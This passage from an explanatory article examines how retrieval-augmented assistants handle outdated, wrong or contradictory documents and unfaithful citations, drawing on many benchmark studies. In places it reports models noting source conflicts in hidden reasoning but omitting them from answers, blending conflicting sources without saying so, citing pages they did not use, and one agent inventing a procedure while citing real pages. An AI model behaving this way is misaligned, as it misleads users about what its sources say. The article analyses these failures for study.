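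For the benefits office's local rates and deadlines, *a* is close to zero, so the limit is close to 100%. The office should have its assistant follow the pages on those subjects even if many of them are out of date. On general subjects that the model knows well, a few outdated pages can cancel the benefit of following the documents. The calculation compares following documents with having none, and a permissive prompt with the same documents might do better than either.

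### Pages that were never right

In *RAGSTRESS*, Yang, Ma and Du (2026) damaged a document collection in controlled ways. They turned each multiple-choice question from a set covering 57 academic subjects into a short reference article that stated the correct answer. Claude 3 Haiku then wrote 12 damaged versions of each article. Five models answered 700 questions under 15 conditions, giving 52,500 answers. The prompt did not tell the models to trust or distrust the articles. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. In the "wrong articles" column, each article confidently asserted a wrong option.

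| Model | No articles | Correct articles | Wrong articles | Mixed collection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.7 | 99.4 | 52.2 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.6 | 99.7 | 74.7 | 95.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 77.1 | 99.9 | 50.4 | 91.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 83.1 | 100.0 | 29.9 | 81.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 42.3 | 98.6 | 27.2 | 74.7 |

Correct articles more than doubled Llama 3.1 8B's score and brought every model close to 100%. Wrong articles pushed all five models below their scores with no articles. Qwen3-32B scored higher than Claude Opus 4.6 without articles but 45 points lower with wrong ones, so how much a model knows is a weak predictor of whether it will use that knowledge against a bad document. A strict prompt to use only the sources would also tell Claude Opus 4.6 to stop resisting wrong articles, and that resistance kept its score at 74.7%.

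The mixed collection did much less harm, although about 79% of the articles retrieved from it were damaged. One reason is that half the kinds of damage only added irrelevant sentences or a typing error in a number, and left the correct answer in place. Typing errors lowered scores by only 3.5 to 10 points on average, partly because the questions were multiple-choice. The article still named the correct option by its letter, so a model could choose it despite the garbled figure. At the benefits office, a page that gives £880 instead of £88 would lead to a wrong answer. Yang and colleagues also warn that one model generated all the damage, so the results are better for comparing models and kinds of error than for predicting failure rates in a working system.

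A model may be especially likely to accept an error if it appears in an approved collection. *MedMisBench* (Zhou, Zou and colleagues, 2026) tested models with false medical claims and varied who appeared to be making them. Each claim was placed next to the question instead of in a retrieved document, and the models were not restricted to it. The test has 10,932 medical questions and 48,889 pairings of a wrong option with a misleading sentence that supports it. Across 11 model configurations, one such sentence lowered average accuracy from 71.1% to 38.0% and overturned 51.5% of the answers that had been correct.

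The sentence overturned 18.5% of correct answers when it came from a patient, 65.2% when it was a plain statement with no source, and 69.5% when it appeared to come from a guideline or other clinical document. Sentences that invented an exception to a rule overturned 64.1% of correct answers, and those that gave a false threshold overturned 60.9%, compared with 20.9% for irrelevant details that seemed significant. Benefits guidance consists largely of thresholds and exceptions, and the office presents all of it as official.

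More reasoning did not reliably help. At a higher effort setting, GPT-5.4 lost 36.1% of its correct answers instead of 39.6%, but Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 65.0% instead of 61.7%. Warning three models that the added text might be false or outdated reduced the share of overturned answers by 10 to 14 percentage points. Web search helped Gemini 3.1 Pro more, reducing its losses on one set of very hard questions from 81.5% to 16.1%, although the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still lost 40.7% of its correct answers. Source restriction rules out web search unless the developer has approved the sites the model would consult.

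Zhou and colleagues also asked a panel of clinicians, clinical students and clinical researchers to review 89 responses to misleading text. Of these, 34 (38.2%) were wrong, had adopted the false claim and could have caused serious harm. This percentage doesn't apply to all responses, because the sample contained more failures than usual. The panel judged at least 84% of the sample wrong, compared with an average of 62% across the whole test.

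### Why an instruction to decline does not catch the error

Operators often tell a model to decline when its documents are inadequate. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested whether this instruction protects against a wrong document as well as a missing one. Three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, answered questions from two public collections under a prompt that told them to use only the passages. One version of the prompt also told them to abstain if the passages didn't contain enough information.

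For the missing-evidence condition, Setiawan gave the models five passages that covered related subjects but did not contain the answer. For the misleading condition, he replaced the answer in a genuine passage with something of the same type and added four passages without the answer. In one passage, he replaced the singer Tami Lynn with Anne Archer. He was able to make such a replacement for 532 of the 1,000 questions.

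Each model answered no more than 1% of the questions when the evidence was missing, but when it was misleading, they answered 41.6% on average, ranging from 13.6% to 74.3% across models and question collections. In 63% of those answers, the model repeated the planted error. Asking the models to reason first about whether the passages were sufficient reduced the average answer rate only to 37.8%.

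Setiawan counts every answer to a misleading passage as a failure. But under source restriction, a model that repeats the planted name is following its prompt. The model has to judge whether the passages contain enough information, and a passage with a false answer does. An outdated allowance page also contains an answer, so it meets Joren and colleagues' definition of sufficient context.

Setiawan also tried using the model's own knowledge as a check. The model answered once from the passages and once from memory. If it was reasonably confident in its answer from memory and the two disagreed, the system declined to answer. This cut the share of questions answered when the passages were misleading to 13.3%, but it also cut the share answered when the passages were good from 79.3% to 33.4%. The models' memory was a poor check because it gave the right answer to only 12% of the questions used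 in the misleading condition. The study did not include larger models, which can answer more questions correctly from memory.

The value of such a check varies with the subject. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) proposes a method that lets a model's own knowledge count against a document. On documents altered to be wrong, the method outperformed a system that simply read the text, by 35.6 percentage points with a Qwen model and 16.4 with a Llama model. On questions about housing statutes, the models' own knowledge was wrong 60% of the time while the retrieved text was right, and with Qwen the method did worse at its planned setting than simply reading the text. A benefits office's rules are more like the housing statutes, so with this method its assistant would often override a correct page with a wrong answer.

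A model could instead repeat the page's answer and tell the user it may be wrong. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, tested how often models do this unprompted. They gave five recent models documents that contradicted facts the models had repeatedly answered correctly. Only about a third of the responses mentioned a conflict. The most common failure was to adopt the document's answer without comment. Gemini and two open models sometimes noted the conflict in their reasoning, which users often can't see, but left it out of the answer.

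Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep the correct answer, though this doesn't show that mentioning it caused them to. For the benefits office, even a warning that the allowance may have changed would be useful, because the claimant could phone to check. But if the warning comes from the model's memory, a strict prompt forbids it because the pages don't support it, so the office would have to permit such warnings explicitly.

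### Whether dates help

Ahmed and colleagues tested whether a model can work out that a page is old when the page shows its date. They used 50 reversed recommendations for which official sources showed when the old recommendation stopped applying. The model saw the same historical text twice, with the same question and the same two answer options. In one version, the question was dated while the text was still valid, so the old answer was correct. In the other, the question was dated after the text had been replaced, so the new answer was correct.

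The researchers measured how much less often the model chose the old answer after the text stopped being valid than while it was valid. A model that always switches at the right time scores 100 percentage points, and one that ignores the date scores zero. They repeated the test after stating explicitly when the text stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table.

| Model | Dates only | End date stated in a sentence | End date stated in a table |
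|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

With dates alone, Qwen2.5-72B made 6 of the 50 required switches and Llama 3.1 70B made 7. Once the prompt stated when the text stopped applying, Qwen2.5-72B made all 50, whether the end date was given in a sentence or a table. Llama 3.1 70B made 47 with a sentence and all 50 with a table. The smaller models improved far less, so an operator can't rely on a small model to apply an end date correctly.

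The poor results with dates alone are understandable, because a document's date doesn't show whether anything has replaced it. A document from 2015 may still be correct in 2026. To reject it, the model has to remember the change from training. With an end date, the model only has to compare two dates. Tests inside the two large models are consistent with this. Copying the internal state for a valid date into a prompt with a later date pushed the models back towards the old answer, and some of the same components also helped with ordinary comparisons of dates and numbers.

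The models in this experiment could always choose the new answer from the two options, so the experiment did not test whether a model declines to give a current answer when its sources contain only the old one. For example, if the benefits office's only allowance page says that £84 applied until 31 March, a restricted assistant should decline to give a current rate.

Flagging a text as possibly outdated also does not reliably prevent a wrong answer. In a separate test, Ahmed and colleagues asked models to label each of the 87 medical recommendations as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama 3.1 8B labelled all the outdated ones superseded, but also 39 of the current ones. Qwen2.5-7B labelled 76 of the outdated ones uncertain. When the researchers told the models to follow the documents, Llama still answered wrongly on 35 of 53 questions for which it had labelled the outdated text superseded.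 Qwen answered wrongly on 36 of 49 for which it had labelled the text uncertain.

### How often search returns the old version

An outdated page can do harm only if the search returns it. In *HoH*, Ouyang, Pan and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens. They compared monthly copies of Wikipedia from June to November 2024, found the facts that had changed, and wrote 96,124 questions about them. Their search engine held both the old and new versions of each article.

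When the search ignored dates, the top five results included a current document for 87% of questions and an outdated one for 88%. This is unsurprising, because the software looks for similar text, and last year's allowance page and this year's may differ by a single digit. Weighting the search towards recent documents reduced the share of questions with an outdated result to 50%, but the share with a current one also fell, to 70%.

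Adding an outdated passage made the models less accurate even when the current one was present. With one current passage and two irrelevant ones, Llama 3.1 70B answered 93% of questions correctly and gave wrong or misleading answers to 4%. Adding one outdated passage lowered correct answers to 81% and raised wrong or misleading ones to 15%. For Qwen2.5-7B, correct answers fell from 77% to 54%, and wrong or misleading ones rose from 4% to 20%. This happened even though the prompt included the current date, the date of each passage, and an instruction to prefer the latest information. The models gave harmful answers more often when the search found only outdated passages than when it found nothing relevant, because with nothing relevant they often answered that they didn't know.

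Hu and colleagues argue that *HoH* makes the task too easy. Nearly all of its misleading documents are older than the correct one, so a model can usually succeed by choosing the newest. On the real web, a newer page may answer a slightly different question, or an unreliable site may republish old figures under a new date. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed mainly because of conflicting information, after the search had already found what they needed. The researchers also checked the official answers to questions they had taken from earlier tests, and found that 86% of the errors were due to changes in the world.

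Ahmed and colleagues tried to put current documents first with a fixed formula:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text contains explicit wording about replacing earlier guidance

Each question had one current document and two outdated ones. When the dates were correct, the formula reduced poisoning rates by 4.6 to 10 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o in medicine and law, but the rates were still between 53% and 61%. Without dates, the changes were small and not statistically significant. With incorrect dates, the formula never selected the current document.

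Incorrect dates are easy to create by accident. If an editor fixes a spelling mistake on the £84 page in June, the system may record the page as newer than the one that gives £88. An accurate publication date can also mislead. Suppose the office publishes next year's rates in January and revises this year's page in February. From April, the January page applies, although it is older. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) makes this point about law and regulation, and argues that a system should exclude a document that a later rule has replaced, instead of just ranking it lower.

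### Recording when a fact expires

A single date for the whole page is often too coarse. The allowance page may contain last year's rate next to eligibility rules that haven't changed for a decade, so removing the page would also remove correct guidance. *NuggetIndex* (2026) argues that a system should store validity for each fact. The office could give the £84 figure a start and end date and leave the eligibility rules without an end date.

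Public bodies are relatively well placed to do this. *TimelyRAG* (2026) notes that collections of regulations often state effective periods and amendment dates, while other documents may not. A benefits rate normally comes with the date it takes effect, but an internal note on how staff certify documents probably doesn't, so someone would have to set a date for reviewing it.

Software can apply these dates before the text reaches the model, so the model doesn't have to compare them. On 1 April, the system would stop supplying £84 even if nobody had yet published the new rate. The assistant would then have no current figure and should decline to give one, unless it answers from memory. The claimant would still have to phone the office, but wouldn't plan a budget around last year's allowance.

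## When approved documents contradict one another

One of the benefits office's pages gives people 21 days to ask for a review of a decision, and another gives them 30, so there is a source for either deadline.

Source restriction therefore permits either deadline and gives no reason to prefer one. The "according to" test compares a claim with a passage, so a developer who applies it to a whole collection has to decide what happens when one page supports a claim and another contradicts it. The assistant may state either deadline if support from any page is enough, but neither if a contradiction cancels that support. The strict prompts from OpenAI and Canedo don't specify which rule to use.

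The search may find only one of the two pages, which leaves the model with a single clear answer to repeat. Two claimants who word the same question differently could then get different deadlines, each with a working link.

### Possible replies

When the search does return both pages, the assistant could reply in at least six ways.

| Reply | Example | What it needs that the rule doesn't supply |
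|---|---|---|
| Pick one | "You have 30 days." | A reason to prefer that page |
| Blend them | "You have between 21 and 30 days." | A page that supports the combination |
| Report both | "One page gives 21 days and another gives 30." | An instruction to look for contradictions and mention them |
| Refuse | "I couldn't find a clear deadline." | A decision that contradictory pages count as no answer |
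| Rank by date | "You have 30 days, according to the newer page." | Reliable dates, and evidence that the newer page replaced the older one |
| Rank by authority | "You have 21 days, according to the regulations." | A ranking of the office's documents |

Picking the wrong page can harm the claimant. Someone told 30 days when the limit is 21 may apply too late, and someone on day 25 who is told 21 when the limit is 30 may give up a review they could still have had. Blending is the only reply in the table that breaks the rule outright, because no page supports it.

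Together, the two pages imply that anyone who applies within 21 days meets either deadline, so an assistant that refuses to answer withholds useful information. The most helpful reply would give both figures, advise applying within 21 days, and tell anyone who has passed day 21 to contact the office at once. Some contradictions leave no such safe option. If one page told claimants to reapply after moving house and another told them not to, the assistant could only report the disagreement and refer them to staff.

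Models also rank sources without being asked. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) reports that all the models it tested preferred information with a named source to information without one. When sources conflicted, the models favoured governments over newspapers, and newspapers over individuals and social media users. That ranking is sensible, but the operator didn't choose it, and it doesn't help when two pages from the same office conflict. The order in which the claims appeared tended to matter more where source preferences were weaker (rank correlation −0.4), so the office's answer might depend on which page the software puts first.

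### Why documents disagree

The right reply depends on the cause of the disagreement. Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *DRAGged into Conflicts*, proposed categories for search results and a suitable response to each. One category is no conflict, which calls for a direct answer without hedging. The others are listed below, each with a way it could explain the office's two deadlines.

| Cause | Example from the study | Suitable response | The office's deadlines |
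|---|---|---|---|
| Different meanings of the question | The biggest airport, by land area or by passengers | Combine the answers and explain what each refers to | 21 days applies to one benefit and 30 to another. |
| Real dispute | Whether fasting helps people with diabetes | Summarise each side neutrally | Two departments interpret an unclear regulation differently. |
| Old against new | How many countries recognise same-sex marriage | Give the latest figure, and mention older ones if useful | The office extended the limit from 21 days to 30. |
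| Error against fact | When the fifth season of *Prison Break* came out | Ignore the mistaken source | Someone typed 21 instead of 30. |

The two figures alone don't show which explanation is correct. The rest of the page might, but a RAG system often gives the model only a short extract. Cattan and colleagues found this problem in search-engine extracts about when Toyota "first" came. The extracts gave dates including 1933, 1937 and 1955, but the full articles described different events, such as the creation of a company division and the release of the first cars. Software that separates "You have 21 days" from a heading naming the benefit could create a contradiction that the original pages don't contain.

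Researchers also disagree about whether a model should answer. Joren and colleagues count contradictory text as insufficient context, and RefusalBench lists contradictory facts as a reason to decline, but Cattan and colleagues don't recommend refusal for any of their categories. Their approach suits an assistant that can write a paragraph explaining the dispute, which a system that must return a single date can't do.

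### How well models handle each kind of conflict

To test these responses, Cattan and colleagues built a benchmark called CONFLICTS, with 458 questions and an average of 9.2 Google results for each. Two annotators labelled each question independently and resolved their differences, and a third reviewed the result. They found 161 questions with no conflict, 115 with complementary answers (the "different meanings" row above), 115 with conflicting opinions or research findings, 62 with outdated information, and 5 with misinformation. The researchers chose questions likely to produce disagreement, so these proportions don't show how common each kind is in ordinary searches.

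Gemini 2.5 Flash was the best model at naming the category, and it was right 65.3% of the time. Answering "no conflict" every time would have scored 35%. With an ordinary prompt, models gave the suitable kind of response 59% to 68% of the time. That rate rose by an average of 24 percentage points when the prompt stated the correct category, and by 9 points when the model had to work out the category first.

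These are the results for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash with extended reasoning, in per cent.

| Kind of conflict | Ordinary prompt | Model names the category first | Correct category supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.4 | 74.7 | 90.1 |
| Complementary answers | 83.3 | 83.3 | 94.7 |
| Outdated information or misinformation | 74.2 | 75.8 | 80.3 |
| Conflicting opinions | 36.2 | 73.3 | 87.9 |

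Almost all of the improvement from naming the category first came from real disputes, where the score doubled. The score fell slightly when there was no conflict. In a sample of 40 failures, the model often gave only one side of a dispute, or strongly favoured one side, but hedged on questions that had a clear answer. Telling the model to express more uncertainty in general would therefore fix the first error and worsen the second.

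The same study shows why a high score for support is little evidence that a model handles contradictions well. With the ordinary prompt, the search results supported 98.5% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's factual sentences, but only 62.0% of its responses were of a suitable kind. One model wrote that the fifth season of *Prison Break* "premiered on April 4, 2017" and then that the season "was released on May 30, 2017". It cited a page for each date, and each page gave that date, so checking each sentence against its own citation would find no error. The second page was wrong, since the season ended on 30 May, but the model presented the two dates as separate events.

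### Checking each claim against every document

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, proposed a measure designed to detect such cases. A language model splits an answer into separate claims and compares each one with every supplied document. It labels the document as supporting the claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. For each claim, let *D*⁺ be the set of supporting documents and *D*⁻ the set of contradicting ones. The method gives two scores, both better when lower:

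- CS-C = the share of claims for which *D*⁺ and *D*⁻ each contain at least one document
- CS-R = the average over all claims of |*D*⁻| / (|*D*⁺| + |*D*⁻|)

Suppose the benefits assistant writes, "You have 30 days to ask for a review. You must ask in writing." One page supports both claims, and a second contradicts the deadline but doesn't mention writing. One of the two claims is in conflict, so CS-C is 0.5. The ratios are 1/2 for the deadline and 0 for the writing requirement, so CS-R is 0.25. Liu and colleagues contrast their measures with FActScore, an earlier one that accepts a claim if any document supports it, so it would give this answer full marks.

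The researchers asked three models to write three-paragraph reports on 100 contentious subjects, using passages known to disagree. One version of the prompt didn't mention conflict, another told the model to hedge and consider all perspectives, and a third added detailed rules about attributing claims and noting disagreements. The table gives CS-C as a percentage.

| Model | No mention of conflict | Told to hedge | Detailed rules |
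|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 51.3 | 50.4 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 52.7 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9 | 52.0 | 55.8 |

About half the claims in these reports were supported by one supplied document and contradicted by another, and the instructions barely changed this. The two scores together also imply that, for a typical disputed claim, at most about a third of the documents that took a position opposed it, so the models were mostly reporting the majority view.

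However, the score can penalise a careful report, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, so the models may not have presented half their claims as settled. If the assistant writes "One page gives 21 days" and "Another gives 30 days", the method may treat these as two disputed claims and give the worst possible CS-C. If it writes "The pages give different deadlines, 21 days and 30 days", and the method keeps that as one claim, each page supports part of it and the score is zero. The detailed rules encouraged the first style, which may be why those rules seemed not to help.

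The method is more reliable at deciding whether a given claim is in dispute. Using Gemini 3.5 Flash, it was right on 93.5% of 2,293 test items. Its verdicts can also improve answers. On a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, the researchers told Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite where its sources conflicted and asked it to answer again. Among the questions with a detected conflict, the model corrected 37 of 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of 171 right ones to wrong. For GPT-4.1 mini, the figures were 16 of 43 and 8 of 207.

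In one case, a model correctly answered that only importing and selling chewing gum are illegal in Singapore. It then switched to the wrong answer because several official-looking pages stated that chewing it was illegal too. ConflictScore gives every document equal weight, so it can show that sources disagree but not which of them to believe.

### Noticing a conflict or blending it away

Counting pages is also unreliable because they may not be independent. If three of the office's pages give 30 days because their editors copied the same leaflet, they amount to one source. Zhao, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, account for this in a series of checks that stops at the first failure:

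1. The answer cites a relevant document for its main claim.
2. At least two cited documents support the claim.
3. Their evidence comes from at least two separate origins.
4. If the retrieved documents conflict, the answer acknowledges it.
5. The answer identifies which source takes which position. If there is no conflict, it must instead summarise the sources without overstating or understating them.
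6. In a conflict, the answer weighs the sources sensibly by authority, date and consistency.

An answer that treats conflicting documents as if they agreed fails the fourth check, which the researchers call source blending. The answer "Information online is inconsistent" passes the fourth check but fails the fifth because it doesn't connect any source to a position. An answer can pass the last check without choosing a side if it states that the evidence is insufficient and explains what is missing. For the benefits office, an answer that gives both deadlines and states that neither page has a date would probably pass.

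The researchers applied these checks to 256 answers from Tencent's Yuanbao search assistant that an automatic check had already accepted as correct. In 85 of them (33.2%), all the cited pages traced back to one origin. Of the 144 answers that reached the fourth check, 54 involved a conflict between sources. In 32 of those 54, more than half, the assistant ignored the conflict and gave the user no sign that the sources disagreed. In another 16 it acknowledged the conflict without proper attribution, and in 1 it weighed the sources badly. The remaining 5 answers passed every check.

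Zhao and colleagues then trained a small model to apply the checks and used its scores as a reward for training another model, Qwen3-8B. The score runs from 1, for an answer that fails the first check, to 7, for one that passes them all. On 512 questions with fixed search results, the average score that a separate judge gave Qwen3-8B's answers rose from 2.83 to 4.19.

Much of that gain came from better citation. Before training, 161 answers reached the fourth check and 63 of them (39%) failed it by ignoring a conflict. After training, 316 reached it and 110 (35%) failed. The two rates aren't strictly comparable because different answers reached the check each time, but they suggest only a small improvement in noticing contradictions. The reward didn't depend on whether the answer was true, and most of the data was in Chinese and came from one service.

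### Training models to assess the documents first

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues, in *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025, revised 2026), trained four open models to write out their reasoning before answering. In this "trace", the model judges whether each document supports an answer and names the kind of conflict, using the categories from CONFLICTS. It then answers with citations or refuses. The researchers trained the models on 862 examples and tested them on 736 others with three prompts of different lengths.

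The clearest gain was in deciding when to refuse. The researchers measured this with an F1 score, which combines the share of a model's refusals that were necessary with the share of necessary refusals it made. Every trained model scored at least 0.826, compared with a maximum of 0.429 for the untrained models under any prompt. The trained models also kept citing supporting documents when the researchers cut the prompt to 40 words, while the untrained models almost stopped.

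This is less relevant to the two deadlines than it seems, because the 128 questions that required a refusal had documents that didn't contain enough information. An annotation panel marked only 3.6% of those documents as supporting an answer, so the gain is mainly in recognising missing evidence. The trace produced only part of that gain. Under the 40-word prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.015 before training, 0.796 after training on final answers alone, and 0.934 after training with the trace.

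Results on handling the conflicts themselves were weaker. Under the longest prompt, training changed the share of responses that suited the kind of conflict by −3 to +13 percentage points. The automatic judges agreed only moderately with people on this measure (a kappa of 0.41, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance), and hardly at all for misinformation (0.15). On questions with one correct answer, the trained models gave that answer more often in 7 of 12 comparisons, which is consistent with chance.

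The method also has drawbacks. The trained models refused between 1% and 12% of answerable questions, depending on the model and the question set. Outputs from two of the models were about ten times as long as those from versions trained only on answers, so each reply would take more time and money to produce. An operator could hide the trace from claimants but would still pay to generate it.

### Whether the model's own knowledge should break ties

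A prompt that tells a model to ignore its training forbids it from using what it knows to choose between two approved pages that disagree. This seems wasteful when the model knows the answer. An operator would also struggle to detect a violation, because one of the pages would still support the answer when it was checked against the documents.

Suppose exactly one of two contradictory pages is right. Let *h* be the probability that the model's answer from memory matches the correct page, and *w* the probability that it matches the wrong one. If the model uses its memory only when its answer matches one of them, it picks the correct page in those cases with probability *h*/(*h* + *w*), which is better than a coin toss when *h* is greater than *w*. This probability is 86% when *h* = 0.6 and *w* = 0.1, but 20%, worse than a coin toss, when *h* = 0.1 and *w* = 0.4.

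Both *h* and *w* depend on why the pages conflict. If one page gives the UK emergency number as 999 and another gives 909, *h* is close to 1 and the model should use its memory to choose. If the office changed its deadline after the model's training ended, the model can only have learned the old one, so its memory favours the outdated page. For most of the office's local rules, *h* and *w* are both close to zero and the tie remains. In a real dispute, memory only adds the model's existing opinion. When the pages answer different versions of the question, choosing either one drops a correct answer. Memory is therefore a good tie-breaker mainly when one page has made a mistake about a well-known, stable fact.

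In *When Abundance Conceals Weakness*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave six models two contradictory sources in different languages. A model that already knew the correct answer was more likely to choose the correct source, but a wrong belief could lead it to reject correct evidence. Without sources, the models answered only 33% to 60% of the English questions about people, places and things correctly, so wrong beliefs were common. The researchers switched off extended reasoning and asked for very short answers, so the models had no chance to report the disagreement.

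*Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (2023) gave a model two pieces of evidence that agreed with its memory and two that contradicted it. It reports that the model's answers matched its memory 65% of the time. *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024) found a similar bias within a single document. A model with a wrong answer in memory was less likely to accept a correction if the text also contained that wrong answer. Further training reduced the effect but didn't remove it. A model that remembers last year's rate could therefore repeat it when a page mentions that rate before giving the new one.

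Models can prefer one passage over another for reasons other than what they have memorised. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) examined why models favoured passages written by a language model over retrieved ones. The bias remained when the model's memorised answer matched neither passage, and the models rarely gave that answer. An assistant that supplies only a handful of passages may rely more on memory. Jeripity Venkata cites earlier work in which models given 50 to 100 passages repeated a memorised answer less than 3.6% of the time.

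It is safer for the model to use its knowledge to flag a suspected error for staff, who can find out why the two deadlines differ. The model often can't do that from the text. The office could also look for contradictions before claimants ask about them. Liu and colleagues' method took about six hours to check 2,293 items with Claude Haiku 4.5, or roughly ten seconds each. Comparing every pair of 1,000 pages would take almost 500,000 checks, so starting with pages that the search returns together for common questions would be more practical. Until staff have corrected the pages, the prompt should specify which documents take priority and tell the assistant to report both deadlines when that doesn't settle which one applies.

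## Citations that do not support the answer or did not produce it

When the benefits office's assistant gives a review deadline, a claimant can check it by following the link. The linked page may give a different deadline or not mention one. Even if the page supports the deadline, the model may have produced the deadline from its training and only afterwards found a page to cite.

Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish citation correctness, which is whether the cited document supports the statement, from citation faithfulness, which is whether the document had a causal effect on the statement. Their formal definition of a faithful citation also requires support, but the two questions are easier to follow separately. When a model answers from memory and then cites a document that seems to fit, they call this post-rationalisation.

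| | The page supports the claim | The page does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| **The model used the page** | It read "30 days" and wrote "30 days". | It read "30 days" and wrote "30 working days". |
| **The model did not use the page** | It remembered 30 days and linked to a page that agrees. | It remembered 30 days and linked to a page about interviews. |

A claimant who follows the link can check whether the document supports the answer, but not whether the model used the document to produce it. Source restriction, as defined at the start, also requires only that a document support the claim, however the model arrived at it.

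### How often the cited page supports the claim

In February and March 2023, Liu, Zhang and Liang put 1,450 queries to four commercial search engines that wrote answers with links, an early audit reported in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023). Annotators used the "according to" test to score citation recall and citation precision. Recall is the share of factual sentences that their citations fully support, and precision is the share of citations that support the sentence they accompany. Linking every sentence to every page on the web would give high recall but very low precision. The annotators also rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

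| System | Citation recall | Citation precision | Perceived usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 58.7% | 89.5% | 4.34 |
| NeevaAI | 67.6% | 72.0% | 4.48 |
| perplexity.ai | 68.7% | 72.7% | 4.56 |
| YouChat | 11.1% | 63.6% | 4.62 |
| Average | 51.5% | 74.5% | 4.50 |

YouChat often gave no citation, and without it the average recall would be 65%. The systems with the most accurate citations seemed the least useful (correlation −0.96). Liu, Zhang and Liang suggest that this is because copying from a page makes a citation accurate but doesn't ensure that the copied text answers the question. When they asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied statements about biological evolution from its sources. The correlation is weak evidence of a general rule, because it comes from only four systems, whose usefulness scores were within 0.3 points of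 each other. The explanation is still plausible, because evasive answers can also score well on measures of support without answering the question.

The versions tested in 2023 are now out of date, but later studies found similar problems. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) automated the check with a system called SourceCheckup. GPT-4 wrote one question from each of 1,200 web pages, split equally among the Mayo Clinic, the medical reference UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. Five models answered the questions and cited sources. GPT-4 then split each answer into statements, checked each statement against every source in the answer, and counted it as supported if any source backed it, even one the model had cited for something else. On a sample of 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4's verdicts matched the majority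 view of three doctors 88% of the time.

Depending on the model, about 50% to 90% of the answers contained at least one unsupported statement. The models without web access often invented links, and only 40% to 70% of their links led to a working page. GPT-4 with web search didn't have that problem, but about 30% of its statements were unsupported and nearly half its answers were not fully supported.

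Those two figures suggest that errors cluster within answers. If each statement independently had a 70% chance of being supported, an answer with four statements would be fully supported only about a quarter of the time, not half. A reader who finds one bad citation in an answer therefore has reason to check the others.

Recent results vary widely. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two tests of agents that search the web and write long reports. In one, citation accuracy ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. In the other, the best system scored 65% for citation quality.

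*OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test built on unsolved biomedical research questions, reports a much lower figure. Of 4,649 citations to real papers or records, 37.4% supported the claim, 46.7% supported part of it, and 15.9% pointed to the wrong paper. The last figure was 10.6% when a second judge model assessed the citations. Support was low partly because nobody has published a full answer to an unsolved problem. The score also excludes partial support, which would raise it from 37% to 84% if counted as success.

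A citation that supports only part of a sentence can be worse for a claimant than one that supports none of it. Suppose the assistant writes that claimants have 30 days to request a review and must do so by post, but links to a page that gives only the deadline. A claimant who sees "30 days" on the page may assume that it confirms the postal requirement too.

Systems that divide work among several agents can lose the connection between a claim and its source. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces one case in which a search agent made up a software procedure and cited real help pages that don't describe it. A second agent put the procedure in its notes, and the agent writing the final report restated it more vaguely and kept the citations. The notes fully supported the vaguer statement, so a checker could find the error only by comparing the statement with the original pages.

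### Unsupported claims in supplied documents

Web search adds its own difficulties, but citations can also fail when the user supplies the documents. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's NotebookLM on a task a reporter might do. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about attempts to ban TikTok in the United States, then asked each tool five questions, from very broad to very specific, with 10, 100 and all 300 documents. ChatGPT accepted at most 100 documents, so it gave 10 responses, while Gemini and NotebookLM gave 15 each.

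Of the 40 responses, 12 contained something the documents didn't support. The rate was 40% for ChatGPT and Gemini and 13% (2 of 15) for NotebookLM, which attaches citations to its answers. Hagar and colleagues think the citations help prevent unsupported claims. That may be right, but the tools also differed in their models and how they handled documents, one author did all the annotation, and with so few responses the gap could be due to chance.

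Hagar and colleagues found that the tools rarely invented names or figures. The tools more often described a document in ways its text didn't justify, such as "written for a general audience", or turned someone's opinion into a fact, which the researchers call attribution drift. For example, one answer repeated a senator's view of TikTok's dangers without attribution.

Attribution drift is easy to miss because the answer's words appear on the cited page. If a benefits office page quotes a charity as saying that reviews usually succeed, and the assistant tells a claimant that reviews usually succeed, the claimant will find that phrase by following the link. But the page shows only that the charity said this.

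Even a correct citation may not be enough. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, distinguishes between whether a source exists, whether it supports the specific claim, and whether it is adequate for what the user intends to do. The office's allowance page exists and supports the claim, but it is inadequate for the user's purpose because it is outdated.

### Correct answers with worse citations

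An answer can stay correct while its citations get worse. In the experiment mentioned earlier, Canedo kept the facts needed for the answer, replaced a growing share of the other facts with irrelevant ones, and scored answers and citations separately.

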